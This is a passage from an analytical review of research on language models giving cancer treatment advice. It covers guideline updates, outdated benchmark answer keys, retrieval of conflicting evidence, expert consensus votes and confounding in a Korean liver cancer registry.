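Huang and colleagues then updated Qwen3-4B with the 2026 NCCN guidelines, comparing retrieval with two methods that change the model itself, retraining and editing. Retraining continued the model's training on 2,530 exercises built around recommendations it had rejected. Editing is meant to change particular facts without affecting the rest. They also tested each version on HealthBench Professional, which is based on clinicians' real conversations with chatbots, to check whether the update had done any damage.

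| Version of Qwen3-4B | SEER-Bench cases correct | HealthBench Professional score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Retrained, best exercise format | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Retrained, three other formats | 61.5% to 62.7% | 0.237 to 0.253 |
| Basic retrieval | 59.6% | 0.177 |
| Retrieval with CARE | 60.0% | 0.195 |
| Editing with RECIPE | 63.8% | 0.099 |
| Editing with AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 0.087 |

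Retraining worked best when several patients shared one list of possible answers, so that the model had to tell similar cases apart. RECIPE came close on staging but reduced the model's general score by more than half. Retrieval helped little, but the basic version supplied only three passages, and the model may have been too small to use them well. A larger model with a better search could do much better.

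It is also unclear how much of the gain from retraining came from new facts. The best version improved by 7.9 points where the rules had changed often and by 6.3 points where they had changed less. Practice with cancer cases of any date might have produced much of that improvement. A version trained on the same number of exercises about unchanged advice would help separate the two effects. The gains also may not carry over to choosing treatments, because SEER-Bench tests staging.

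### Outdated answer keys

When advice changes, a benchmark's answer key can become outdated along with the models. Huang and colleagues had experts compare the answers in MedGUIDE, an earlier benchmark based on 2024 NCCN guidelines, with the latest versions of those guidelines. They found that 92.2% of the liver cancer answers were still valid, but only 43.8% of those for non-small cell lung cancer, whose guideline goes through four to six versions a year.

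After the best form of retraining, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 63.1% to 82.1% on MedGUIDE's liver questions but fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on its lung questions. The model's score on SEER-Bench's lung cases, which have a different answer key, rose from 44.8% to 58.4%. Huang and colleagues conclude that MedGUIDE penalised up-to-date answers.

That is probably part of the explanation. But a perfectly up-to-date model could have scored about 43.8% on the lung questions. The retrained model scored 23.2%, so it must have missed at least 47% of the questions whose answers had not changed.

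The same arithmetic casts doubt on the best scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the answer key on 85.1% of the lung questions and GPT-5.4 on 82.1%. If only 43.8% of the key is still right, each model gave an outdated answer to at least 38% of all the questions. The questions may have contributed to this, since an old one may not offer the new treatment as an option. Claude Opus 4.6, the best at staging, scored 50.6%, so it may have been either weaker on lung cancer or more up to date.

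### What retrieval can fix

Most hospitals can't retrain the models they use, so retrieval is the practical remedy. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) tested models on 630 scenarios based on recent changes to *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians. General web search raised Gemini models' adherence to the new advice by only 4.6 percentage points. The models did much better when the researchers gave them the relevant guidance directly, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the right text. Gemini models also wrote the scenarios and did the grading, although the team had calibrated the grading against physicians' ratings.

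Guan and colleagues found that one set of search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on current advice by 5.6 points, while another lowered it by 3.2. Both changes are smaller than the unexplained gap between the paper's two baseline scores for that model. In one case, the tools found the right guideline along with other web documents, but the model still answered wrongly. Guan and colleagues attribute this mainly to conflicts between the documents.

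Deleted recommendations are especially awkward for retrieval tools. The 2024 European guideline advises doctors to consider sacituzumab govitecan, in a line that closely matches a question about that drug. The 2025 edition has no such line. It still describes the drug's history, according to Huang and colleagues, but a search that ranks passages by similarity to the question could easily put the 2024 text first. A retrieval tool needs the edition and date of every document so that it can leave out those that a newer edition has replaced.

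A document can also be current but written for the wrong place. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote another 731 scenarios on which the US and international editions of *BMJ Best Practice* differ. Web search raised adherence to the international advice by 4.2 points, but adherence was again well below the level the models reached when given the right edition.

### Using AI to keep guidelines current

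Retrieved advice is only as current as the guideline it comes from, and the European bladder cancer guideline took months to reflect a failed trial. LLMs might help panels revise their advice sooner. Knauer, Greß and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, using a German guideline for peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of blood cancers. In August 2025, while the committee's draft was still confidential, they gave two models with web search the 2021 version and asked for an update. The official revision followed in October, with 30 substantive changes. OpenAI's o4-mini-high had predicted 40% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.7%, counting each partial match as half.

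OpenAI's model anticipated all three changes to the classification of the disease but none of the four changes on radiotherapy. Both models tended to overstate the evidence for new treatments, and they presented drugs approved in the United States or Japan as standard care, although the guideline was for German-speaking countries. OpenAI's model invented 12 studies. It reported 11 of 13 trial results correctly in the first half of its draft but 5 of 13 in the second.

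The invented studies are clearly errors, but a missed change is not always one, since another panel might have revised the guideline differently. The test covered only one guideline, and both models were old by the end of 2026.

The models did better on narrower tasks. Given only the names of 80 major trials, the best model extracted the details with up to 99.2% accuracy. Knauer and colleagues also had Gemini look for mistakes in 28 recently updated guidelines and had OpenAI's model check its list. People then verified the results and confirmed a median of 16.5 formal errors per guideline, such as typos and inconsistencies. A few of the other errors could have affected patients, including an invalid scoring formula and an incorrect staging definition. A retrieval tool that quotes a guideline accurately will repeat such mistakes until a panel corrects them.

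## Questions on which trials and experts disagree

A new edition of a guideline can correct advice that a trial has overturned, but it helps less when trials conflict or when no trial has included patients like the one in the clinic. Breast cancer specialists vote on such questions for the St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Conference, held every two years. Invited experts vote beforehand on questions that often describe a particular patient, then discuss the results at the meeting, according to *Radiotherapy statements of the 18th St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Consensus Conference*. The 2025 conference in Vienna drew more than 3,100 participants, according to Morigi (2026), in *The 19th St. Gallen international breast cancer conference*.

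Experts' votes are still opinion, not evidence. *Highlights of the 17th St Gallen International Breast Cancer Conference 2021* notes that each vote concerns most patients in a given situation, so an expert who votes for chemotherapy may still advise an individual patient against it. But the votes show how divided the experts are, which the record of a tumour board's decision seldom does.

### Four models answer the panel's questions

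In *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda (2026) put 81 of the 2025 conference's multiple-choice questions to Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 61 and 69 experts had voted on each question. The researchers asked each model each question once, in August and September 2025, before the vote counts were published, and told it to use only evidence from before the conference.

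The models chose the panel's most popular answer 58.6% of the time, and the individual models ranged from 54% to 64%. Random guessing would have scored 29.8%. The chance rate depends on how many options a question offers:

| Options | Models' agreement with the panel's first choice | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 65.0% | 50.0% |
| Three | 66.1% | 33.3% |
| Four | 60.7% | 25.0% |
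| Five or more | 42.6% | 18.8% |

Raw agreement with the panel was lowest on questions with five or more options, but it was still more than twice what random guessing would achieve. On two-option questions the models did not clearly beat chance, though there were only 15 of these. On the other 66 questions, the models chose one of the panel's two most popular answers 77% to 89% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

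To measure how united the panel was on each question, Oseledchyk and colleagues used a formula with the same form as kappa:

consensus strength = 100 × (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

P is the share of experts who chose the most popular answer, and k is the number of options. If 55% of experts choose one of four options, consensus strength is (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 40 out of 100. With two options, the same 55% gives only 10, because an even split would already give each option 50%.

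Agreement between the models and the panel was below 50% where the panel's consensus was weak and 75% to 100% where the panel was almost unanimous. Each extra point of consensus multiplied the odds of agreement by 1.04, so a 50-point rise multiplied them by about seven. Oseledchyk and colleagues conclude that models amplify the prevailing evidence and that their answers vary more when the evidence is contested.

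However, an ordinary panel member would show much the same pattern. If 45% of experts back the leading option, an expert picked at random has a 45% chance of agreeing with the panel's first choice. The chance is well over 90% on a nearly unanimous question. The study compared the models with random guessing, not with individual panellists, so it does not show that models are worse than experts on contested questions. The models may even fall short of experts more clearly on settled questions.

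The models also disagreed with each other. All four chose the same option on only 29 of the 81 questions, with a kappa of 0.46. The eleven Dutch lung cancer boards had a similar kappa for treatment, 0.43, though the questions were very different. Newer models have since replaced all four, and one run per question is not enough to rank them.

### Where the models departed from the panel

On 40 of the questions, at most two of the four models matched the panel. Oseledchyk, a breast cancer oncologist, reviewed the models' reasoning on these and judged it inferior in 18, defensible in 14 and insightful in 8. In his view, therefore, the models were clearly mistaken in fewer than half of these cases. He was the only person who classified the cases, and he knew both the panel's answers and the models'.

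Half of the 18 failures concerned the use of CDK4/6 inhibitors, drugs that slow cancer cell division, after surgery for hormone-sensitive breast cancer. Two large trials, monarchE for abemaciclib and NATALEE for ribociclib, support this treatment. In seven scenarios none of the models mentioned NATALEE, although one model applied its results correctly elsewhere. Retrieval might not have helped, since that model could evidently find the trial but did not connect it with the patient.

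Some of the insightful answers depended on noticing a trial's limits. One patient had an intermediate score on a gene test and cancer in four lymph nodes. RxPONDER, the trial that might have justified leaving out chemotherapy, had not included patients with that many affected nodes, and the models' argument for chemotherapy accounted for this.

Another answer in the same category is harder to accept because all four models based eligibility for a CDK4/6 inhibitor on the cancer's stage after chemotherapy, whereas the trials had used the stage before it. Oseledchyk and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but think the answers offer a defensible case for less treatment when chemotherapy has cleared the tumour. The answers could equally be a misreading of the trials that happened to produce an interesting idea.

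### Immunotherapy after surgery

One of the failures shows how trials can appear to conflict. Suppose a woman has had surgery to remove an early triple-negative breast tumour and asks whether immunotherapy would lower the risk of its return. The drugs in question, pembrolizumab and atezolizumab, block a signal that tumours use to hold back immune cells.

The evidence in favour comes from KEYNOTE-522, in which patients received chemotherapy with either pembrolizumab or a placebo before surgery. Those on pembrolizumab continued it after surgery and did better than the placebo group, and the treatment is now standard for many patients with this type of cancer. But every patient in the pembrolizumab group started it before surgery, so the trial can't show what the drug would do for someone who starts afterwards.

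The evidence against comes from ALEXANDRA/IMpassion030, which tested this timing by giving patients chemotherapy with or without atezolizumab after surgery. Adding the drug brought no benefit. One possible explanation is that immunotherapy works better while the tumour is still in the body, where immune cells can learn to recognise it.

The models assumed that immunotherapy works when started after surgery because it works when started before. This difference in timing explains the two trials' apparent disagreement. The trials also tested different drugs, so a doctor could argue that pembrolizumab might succeed after surgery where atezolizumab failed. But that argument is a hypothesis, and the models treated the benefit as established despite a negative trial in this woman's situation. The better answer for her is no, with a note that the trial used a related drug.

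### Three guidelines, three grades

In one St. Gallen scenario, the models left out radiotherapy to the armpit for a patient who had only isolated tumour cells remaining in her lymph nodes. This followed the NCCN guideline but not the view of most of the panel. Guidelines also differ, even when their authors have access to the same trials.

Salman, Yehia and colleagues (2026), in *Association of the European Society for Medical Oncology Magnitude of Clinical Benefit*, compared how the NCCN, ESMO and the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) rated 47 uses of breast cancer drugs. Four of the drugs for early disease show the range:

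| Drug | NCCN | ASCO (evidence, recommendation) | ESMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abemaciclib | Category 1, preferred | High, strong | I, A |
| Ribociclib | Category 1, preferred | High, conditional | No rating |
| Pembrolizumab | Category 1, preferred | Moderate, strong | I, A |
| Olaparib | Category 2A, preferred | Moderate, conditional or moderate | I, A |

ESMO's "I, A" means strong evidence from at least one large, well-run randomised trial and a strong recommendation. The evidence for olaparib comes mainly from one large trial, OlympiA, so the same result received the top grade in Europe and a lower one in the United States. The lack of an ESMO rating for ribociclib probably reflects timing rather than a judgement of the drug.

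Agreement was weaker for metastatic disease. Of 21 treatments that NCCN placed in category 1, ESMO gave its top grade to 15 and ASCO gave its top grade to only 8. Salman and colleagues suggest three reasons for the differences.

Experts disagree about how quickly to revise guidelines. The NCCN updates its own continuously, while ASCO and ESMO put changes through a longer formal review. Capivasertib and inavolisib, two drugs for hormone-sensitive metastatic cancer, entered the NCCN guideline before anyone knew whether they lengthened life. The NCCN may therefore recommend a drug that the other two have yet to consider.

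Panels also differ in how far they trust surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for survival or quality of life. The main endpoint in about 55% of the trials was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Researchers can measure this years before overall survival, but a drug that delays growth on a scan does not always help patients live longer, so one panel may act on such a result while another waits for survival data.

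The organisations also appraise evidence differently. The NCCN relies more on expert consensus and what is feasible in practice. More than 85% of the panel must support a category 1 recommendation, but a category 3 recommendation can have as little as 25% of the vote. ASCO and ESMO follow more structured procedures for grading studies, which may be why their ratings resembled each other most, with a rank correlation of 0.48 compared with 0.28 between the NCCN and ASCO. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both placed the drugs in the same order.)

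These explanations fit the pattern, but Salman and colleagues did not test them separately, and they had to convert three grading systems into three broad tiers. It is easier to show that strong evidence does not always mean a large benefit. A large trial can firmly establish that a drug helps only a little. ESMO also scores the size of a drug's benefit, from 1 to 5 for metastatic disease. Of 22 treatments with its top "I, A" recommendation, 10 scored only 1 to 3.

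An instruction to "follow the guidelines" can therefore have more than one correct result. A model given only the NCCN guideline will recommend ribociclib as a preferred treatment, while one given only the ESMO guideline may find nothing to cite. A model given all three guidelines has the same problem as it does with conflicting mutation databases, unless someone has decided which organisation takes precedence.

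### Optional treatment after surgery

A single guideline can also leave a decision open. In the German study by Krollmann and colleagues, six of ChatGPT's 14 major deviations involved such open choices between chemotherapy and surveillance.

The other eight deviations are harder to excuse. Four answers left out treatment for patients with a raised risk of recurrence, two dealt inadequately with cancer in the lining of the abdomen, and two overlooked the implications of a second cancer. The researchers ran each case three times, so the count exaggerates how widespread the problem was. The six optional-treatment deviations could have come from as few as two patients.

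The model's majority answer fully matched the guideline for 8 of 10 patients with pancreatic cancer, 8 of 10 with gastric cancer and 5 of 10 with colorectal cancer. Krollmann and colleagues attribute the difference to how the treatment decisions are structured. Almost every patient without metastases should have chemotherapy after pancreatic surgery if fit enough, whereas the choice after bowel surgery depends on the tumour's microscopic features, genetic markers, earlier treatment, and whether the cancer was in the colon or the rectum. The guideline permits more than one answer at several of these points.

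The results by stage fit this explanation, though the numbers are tiny. The model matched the guideline for all 10 patients with stage I cancer, 5 of 10 with stage II and 6 of 8 with stage III. It did worst at stage II, where doctors most often have to decide whether a small expected benefit justifies chemotherapy. If seriousness alone made cases difficult, it should have done worse at stage III than at stage II.

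Six of the model's major deviations were too aggressive, six were too cautious and two gave no clear recommendation, so it did not consistently favour more treatment or less. Taking the majority answer from three runs removes some of this variation, but Krollmann and colleagues point out that it can also discard a sensible minority answer that a real board would have discussed.

Melanoma shows a similar pattern. In *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma*, Babic, Umihanic and colleagues (2026) gave four models the NCCN and ESMO guidelines and 151 patients' cases. They found that the models' recommendations differed most meaningfully when patients might need drug treatment, including after surgery.

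Researchers could avoid part of this problem by listing every option the guideline permits before they run the model. A recommendation for surveillance would then count as correct wherever the guideline allows it, and the remaining errors would be easier to interpret.

### Weighing studies that disagree

A model that can't rely on a guideline has to weigh the studies itself. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested this with MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews in ten medical specialties. In these reviews, experts collect the studies on a medical question and judge what they show together. Models received the studies behind each review's conclusion. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another, and models could also answer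 that the effect was uncertain or that there were too few data.

The best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 matched them 60.4%. Models did best when one treatment was clearly better and worst when the reviewers called the effect uncertain. They tended to give a definite answer that looked plausible. Extra training on medical text did not help, nor did a prompt telling models to grade each study's design and quality.

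DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions where every individual study agreed with the review's conclusion, but on only 41% where none did. Polzak and colleagues interpret this as a lack of scepticism. A human reviewer may read three positive but badly designed studies and conclude that nobody knows whether the treatment works, while the model accepts their findings.

That is probably part of the explanation, but arithmetic may be another part. Suppose three trials each give an old treatment to 100 patients and a new one to another 100, and in each trial 30 patients die on the old treatment and 20 on the new. No trial's result is statistically significant by itself (p is about 0.10), but the combined result is, with 90 deaths against 60 among 300 patients in each group (p is about 0.004). A model that relied on each trial's result separately would therefore miss the review's conclusion, even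 if it was sceptical enough.

The measure of agreement is also partly circular. Polzak and colleagues decided whether a study agreed with the review by asking DeepSeek V3 to answer the question from that study alone. A question that DeepSeek handles poorly could therefore be put in the "no agreement" group because of the model's mistakes, which would widen the gap between 92% and 41%.

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested scepticism in a more extreme way. They replaced the treatments in 203 MedEvidence questions and the accompanying trials with made-up words, unrelated medicines, household objects or poisons, so that in some trials heroin or a bowling ball improved patients' health. The nine models tested mostly gave the answer that the altered trials supported, without any objection. Even when a prompt encouraged scepticism, no model's rate of "uncertain"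 answers rose by more than 13 percentage points on average.

The questions were about what the given studies showed, so a model could reasonably report a result that nobody should believe. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that the line between faithfulness to a document and safety is unclear. Still, a tool that summarises whatever its search returns needs some other protection against corrupted or fraudulent papers.

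### Contradictory documents

Retrieval tools often return documents that contradict each other, and the order in which a model reads them can change its answer. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six small open-weight models 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it.

| Documents supplied | Average accuracy |
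|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Correct page only | 91.6% |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% |

Reversing the order of the same two pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of a model's answers. Even in the better order, the models were no more accurate with the two pages than with no documents. Larger models may change their answers less often, and the web pages were much cruder than clinical trials. The experiment also required a yes or no answer, so a model could not point out that its sources conflicted.

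A hospital could check for this problem with little effort by running each question twice, with the documents in opposite orders. If the recommendation changes, the evidence alone did not determine the model's answer, however confident that answer sounds. Han and colleagues tried a more elaborate remedy, a detector that predicts which confident answers are wrong. It improved the choice of which questions to answer, but it worked much less well when it had been trained on a different arrangement of documents, and the results of real searches are not labeled by arrangement.

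*Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) provides weaker evidence. The researchers gave five models sets of research abstracts about medicines. They report that answers shared 18.2% fewer words with the official information when the abstracts were highly contradictory than when they were the closest match to the question, but the scores in their results table imply a fall of about 12%. Scores also fell by about 9% with abstracts chosen for being the least contradictory, so most of the fall seems to have come from using less relevant abstracts.

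### Too little doubt or too much

A newer benchmark appears to show the opposite fault from the one MedEvidence found. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight models on 3,602 questions, each with two to four research abstracts. Reviewers had sorted the questions by whether the abstracts were compatible, conflicted only because they studied different conditions, conflicted in substance, or did not answer the question.

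The strongest models usually passed more than 85% of the questions in the other three groups. On the 780 substantive conflicts, the models agreed with the reviewers' conclusion between 4.1% and 33.9% of the time, even after the researchers told them what kind of conflict they faced and how to handle it. The models declined to favor any conclusion in 69% of the failures and misunderstood the evidence in only 1.5%.

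Zhang and colleagues call this an entrenched bias towards hedging. Whether hedging is a fault depends on the question. The benchmark required each answer to give one main conclusion and present the opposing findings as limitations. Its reviewers kept only conflicts in which they thought one side clearly had better support, and in some cases that judgement seems right. For example, when asked about a gene variant and the risk of colorectal cancer, Gemini 3.6 Flash relied on a meta-analysis, which pools many studies, while a smaller Qwen model only listed the studies on each side.

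Other cases are less clearly failures. One question is about how a heart hormone affects renin, an enzyme from the kidneys. Some rat studies report stimulation and others inhibition, and the reviewers chose inhibition. A careful scientist might well decline to choose based on four abstracts. When the stronger models did choose, they often picked a conclusion that differed from the reviewers' but was supported by one of the abstracts. Such answers accounted for 42% of Gemini's failures and 29% of GPT-6.1 Terra's, and some may be reasonable disagreements with the reviewers.

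Zhang and colleagues also ran GPT-6.1 Terra with its reasoning switched off and Gemini with only minimal reasoning, so both might do better with the settings doctors would normally use. When the prompt supplied the type of conflict and the rule for handling it, more models took a position, but more of their answers contained unsupported reasons or contradictions.

MedEvidence penalises a model for giving a firm answer where Cochrane's reviewers remained uncertain, while the newer benchmark, by Zhang and colleagues, penalises it for remaining uncertain where their reviewers made a choice. Training a model to hedge less could therefore raise its score on the newer benchmark and lower it on MedEvidence. To do well on both, a model would have to judge how strong the evidence is, and neither set of results suggests that the models tested do this reliably.

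### What a good answer contains

A doctor who asks about a disputed treatment still has to decide what to do for the patient. A single recommendation is the easiest answer to use, but it hides whether 95% or 45% of experts would agree with it. A range of options is more honest, but a model being tested can protect its score by listing every option. An accurate description of the dispute may not help the doctor decide.

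How a model should answer depends on why the question is unsettled. For immunotherapy after surgery, one trial addressed the question directly, so the model should recommend against it and mention the remaining doubt. For the colorectal patients for whom the German guideline allows either chemotherapy or surveillance, it should give both options and state which facts would favour each. For ribociclib, it should report that the NCCN and ASCO differ in how strongly they recommend the drug, and give the dates of both guidelines. If experts agree on the facts and differ only over how much toxicity a small benefit is worth, the decision should follow the patient's own view.

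First-choice agreement, the main score in the St. Gallen study, gives no credit for such answers. If the panel splits 55% to 45%, a model that names the leading option gets full marks and one that names the other gets none, even though 45% of the experts chose it. Researchers could instead score each answer by the share of experts who chose it, here 0.55 or 0.45. Two experts drawn at random would agree on this question about half the time (0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505), which provides a human baseline. A doctor would learn more from a model that predicted the split than from one that gave either answer.

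Oseledchyk and colleagues prefer to use models as "sparring partners" for the panel, without a vote. They propose a randomised experiment at a future conference, in which some panellists would vote as usual and others would first read an AI summary of the evidence with links to its sources. The main outcome would be the change in the spread of votes.

A narrower spread would not necessarily mean better decisions. Experts who read the same summary might converge because it clarified the evidence or because it left out a trial. Such an omission is realistic, since none of the four models mentioned NATALEE in seven of the 2025 scenarios. Researchers would need to have independent reviewers check each summary for missing trials before the vote, and later compare the votes with the results of trials still under way.

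## Advanced liver cancer in a Korean registry

Researchers can also judge AI advice by whether patients live longer when their treatment matches it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*, did this using data on 13,614 people in a Korean liver cancer registry. Patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT's advice died at a lower rate than the others in early disease, but at a higher rate in advanced disease.

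Yang and colleagues conclude that the models can help in straightforward cases but "lack sufficient contextual awareness" for complex ones. The survival figures are weak evidence for either claim, because doctors don't choose treatments at random.

### Stages and treatments

Hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common primary liver cancer, usually develops in a liver that is already diseased. An operation that removes the tumour can leave the patient with too little working liver to survive. The Barcelona Clinic Liver Cancer (BCLC) system therefore takes account of liver function and general fitness as well as the tumour. Reig, Forner and colleagues (2021), in *BCLC strategy for prognosis prediction and treatment recommendation*, describe these stages:

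| Stage | Typical patient | First treatment to consider | Expected median survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (early) | One tumour, or up to three of 3 cm or less | Surgery, ablation or transplant | Over 5 years |
| B (intermediate) | More tumours, but no invasion of blood vessels or spread beyond the liver | TACE, or for some a transplant or drugs | 2.5 years |
| C (advanced) | Cancer in blood vessels or beyond the liver, in a fairly fit patient | Drugs | 2 years |
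| D (end stage) | Failing liver or very poor general condition, with no prospect of a transplant | Relief of symptoms | 3 months |

There is also a stage 0, for single tumours of up to 2 cm. Ablation destroys a tumour in place, usually with heat from a needle. In TACE (transarterial chemoembolisation), a doctor injects chemotherapy into the artery that feeds the tumour and then blocks the artery. Healthy liver tissue survives because it also receives blood from the portal vein. If the tumour has blocked that vein, TACE can leave healthy tissue without enough blood, which is one reason for caution in stage C.

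Sorafenib was the standard drug for stage C for most of the years the registry covers. It extends survival by an average of only two to three months in patients whose cancer has invaded the large blood vessels, according to *Expanding Indications for Liver Transplantation in the Treatment of Hepatocellular Carcinoma*.

### One treatment for each patient

The patients were diagnosed between 2008 and 2020. In March 2025, the researchers tested ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, which have all since been replaced. They gave each model a spreadsheet of the patients' details and the American and European guidelines from the time of diagnosis, and told it to act as the attending physician and record exactly one treatment per patient.

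A chatbot that receives thousands of rows may write one rule and apply it to all of them instead of considering each patient, and ChatGPT seems to have done something like this. Across the whole study, it agreed with the doctors on TACE for 2,079 patients, which is also the number of stage B patients for whom it agreed with them on any treatment. Apparently it recommended TACE for most or all stage B patients and hardly ever for patients at other stages.

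Gemini's choice matched the treatment the patient had received in 32.7% of cases, ChatGPT's in 31.1% and Claude's in 26.8%. These rates are far lower than a result from Palermo, Italy. In *PHENO-RAG*, Celsa, Giuffrè and colleagues (2025) report that their best system matched the doctors' decision for 86.5% of 489 clinical reports. That system was given much more information, including the patient's other illnesses and earlier treatments, worked examples and relevant guideline passages. Some of the patients in that study were also in complete remission and needed only follow-up.

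But an adviser that followed the BCLC guidelines would have had a match rate about as low in Korea. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in real-life practice for hepatocellular carcinoma patients*, analysed earlier data from the same registry. Among patients diagnosed from 2011 to 2014, doctors gave the treatment that BCLC recommends to 55.0% in stages 0 and A, 58.8% in stage B and 9.7% in stage C. The figure for all stages was 39%, compared with 28% for patients diagnosed before 2011. Korean guidelines accept TACE for more patients than Western ones do, so many of these doctors were probably following local advice, as the doctors in Incheon were when they disagreed with Watson.

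ChatGPT recommended surgery for 839 stage A patients whose doctors had used ablation, and Claude recommended ablation for 530 whose doctors had used surgery. Reig and colleagues report that surgery and ablation offer the same survival for tumours of up to 2 cm, so some of these mismatches were probably not mistakes.

### The reversal

Yang and colleagues compared death rates using the hazard ratio, which here is the rate of death among patients whose treatment matched the advice divided by the rate among the rest. A ratio above 1 means more deaths among the matched patients. The results for ChatGPT were:

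| Stage | Patients | Treatment matched | Hazard ratio, unadjusted | Adjusted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,064 | 1,141 (28.1%) | 0.626 | 0.743 | 0.847 |
| B | 5,265 | 2,079 (39.5%) | 1.091 | 1.008 | – |
| C | 4,285 | 1,015 (23.7%) | 2.271 | 1.650 | 1.513 |

The adjusted and weighted columns account for differences between the patients in two ways. The same reversal appeared for Gemini, whose adjusted ratio rose from 0.902 in stage A to 1.586 in stage C, and for Claude, whose adjusted ratio rose from 0.849 to 1.483.

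The stages are uncertain. The paper's text reports 43.2% of patients in stage A, but its table, whose counts add up to the full 13,614, shows 29.9%. The table has no stage D, although 367 patients were in such poor general condition that they would normally be stage D under BCLC. Stage B accounts for 39% of the patients, compared with 11% to 13% in the analysis by Kim and colleagues.

The ASCO Post's *HCC* reported that the models disagreed with doctors more in late-stage disease. But ChatGPT's agreement with doctors was only slightly lower in advanced disease (23.7%) than in early disease (28.1%), and it was highest in intermediate-stage disease. The case for considering the stages separately therefore depends on survival.

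Yang and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences in the factors that influenced doctors' and models' choices. Stage best predicted both, but after that the doctors' choices depended most on platelet count and blood clotting, which reflect the condition of the liver, while the models' choices depended more on the size and number of tumours and on invasion of the portal vein.

The patients' records fit this account. In stage A, patients whose treatment differed from ChatGPT's advice had worse liver function than those whose treatment matched it. ChatGPT recommended surgery for 843 patients whose doctors had used TACE instead, presumably in many cases because an operation was too risky. In stage C, patients whose treatment differed had better liver function, and only 23.7% of them had cancer that had spread beyond the liver, compared with 62.4% of those whose treatment matched. Doctors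 often gave the first group TACE or another local treatment, although the guidelines recommended drugs.

Liver function therefore probably influenced the doctors' choices more than the models'. It is much harder to establish whether patients lived longer because of this, since people with stronger livers and less widespread cancer tend to live longer whatever treatment they have.

### How sicker patients can reverse the result

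Confounding by indication is the bias that arises when the reason for choosing a treatment also affects survival. It can produce the Korean pattern even if the treatments work equally well.

Suppose 200 patients have advanced cancer, 100 of them fitter and 100 sicker. Within a year, 40% of the fitter patients and 80% of the sicker ones will die, whichever treatment they receive. A model recommends the guideline drug for everyone. Doctors give the drug to 20 of the fitter patients and 80 of the sicker ones, and give the rest TACE.

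Now suppose there are also 200 patients with early cancer, again half fitter and half sicker, with death rates of 10% and 30%. The model recommends surgery for everyone, but the doctors operate on 80 of the fitter patients and 20 of the sicker ones.

| Stage and treatment | Matches the model's advice | Fitter patients | Sicker patients | Deaths within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced, drug | Yes | 20 | 80 | 72 of 100 |
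| Advanced, TACE | No | 80 | 20 | 48 of 100 |
| Early, surgery | Yes | 80 | 20 | 14 of 100 |
| Early, TACE | No | 20 | 80 | 26 of 100 |

Matching the advice appears to reduce deaths in early disease and increase them in advanced disease, even though no treatment in the example affects survival. The advice can also look worse than the doctors' choice when it is actually better. If the drug cut the death rates in advanced disease to 35% and 70%, 63 of the matched patients would die, still well above 48.

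Something similar probably happened in the registry. ChatGPT often recommended best supportive care, which relieves symptoms without treating the cancer. Its match rate for this option was 42.9%, and at least 1,021 patients received something else when it recommended supportive care, which implies about 770 matches. At most about 180 of those seem to have been in stage A, and apparently none were in stage B, so roughly 590 or more of the 1,015 matched patients in stage C probably received only supportive care. When both the doctors and ChatGPT judged a patient too ill for treatment and the patient soon died, the death counted against ChatGPT's advice.

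Some of the bias runs in the other direction. In stage C, 857 patients received only supportive care although ChatGPT had recommended a drug, and their early deaths made the mismatched group look worse. Yang and colleagues also compared patients within each type of treatment. Those whose treatment matched the advice did not consistently outlive the average for that treatment, and in several groups, including stage A patients who had ablation, they did slightly worse. This suggests that much of the difference in survival came from who received which treatment.

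### What weighting can correct

Yang and colleagues tried to correct for this problem with inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them. In the invented advanced group, a fitter patient had a 20% chance of receiving the drug, so each one who did counts as five people (1/0.2). Each sicker patient who received it counts as 1.25 (1/0.8). After weighting, the drug group represents 100 fitter and 100 sicker patients, of whom 60% die. The same calculation for TACE also gives 60%, so the false difference disappears.

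In the Korean data, weighting reduced the excess death rate among matched stage C patients from 127% to 51%. In stage A, the apparent benefit shrank from 37% to 15%. The recorded differences between patients therefore explain more than half of each gap. The rest could be a real effect of treatment or the result of differences the registry did not record.

The registry's most obvious omission is imaging. It did not show where in the liver a tumour lay, how close it was to major blood vessels or whether a surgeon could remove it. The doctors had this information when they chose a treatment, but the models did not. Some mismatches may reflect this missing information rather than poor judgement. The weighting could not correct for the missing information either. If the invented registry had not recorded fitness, every patient would have received the same weight and the gap between 72 and 48 deaths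 would have remained.

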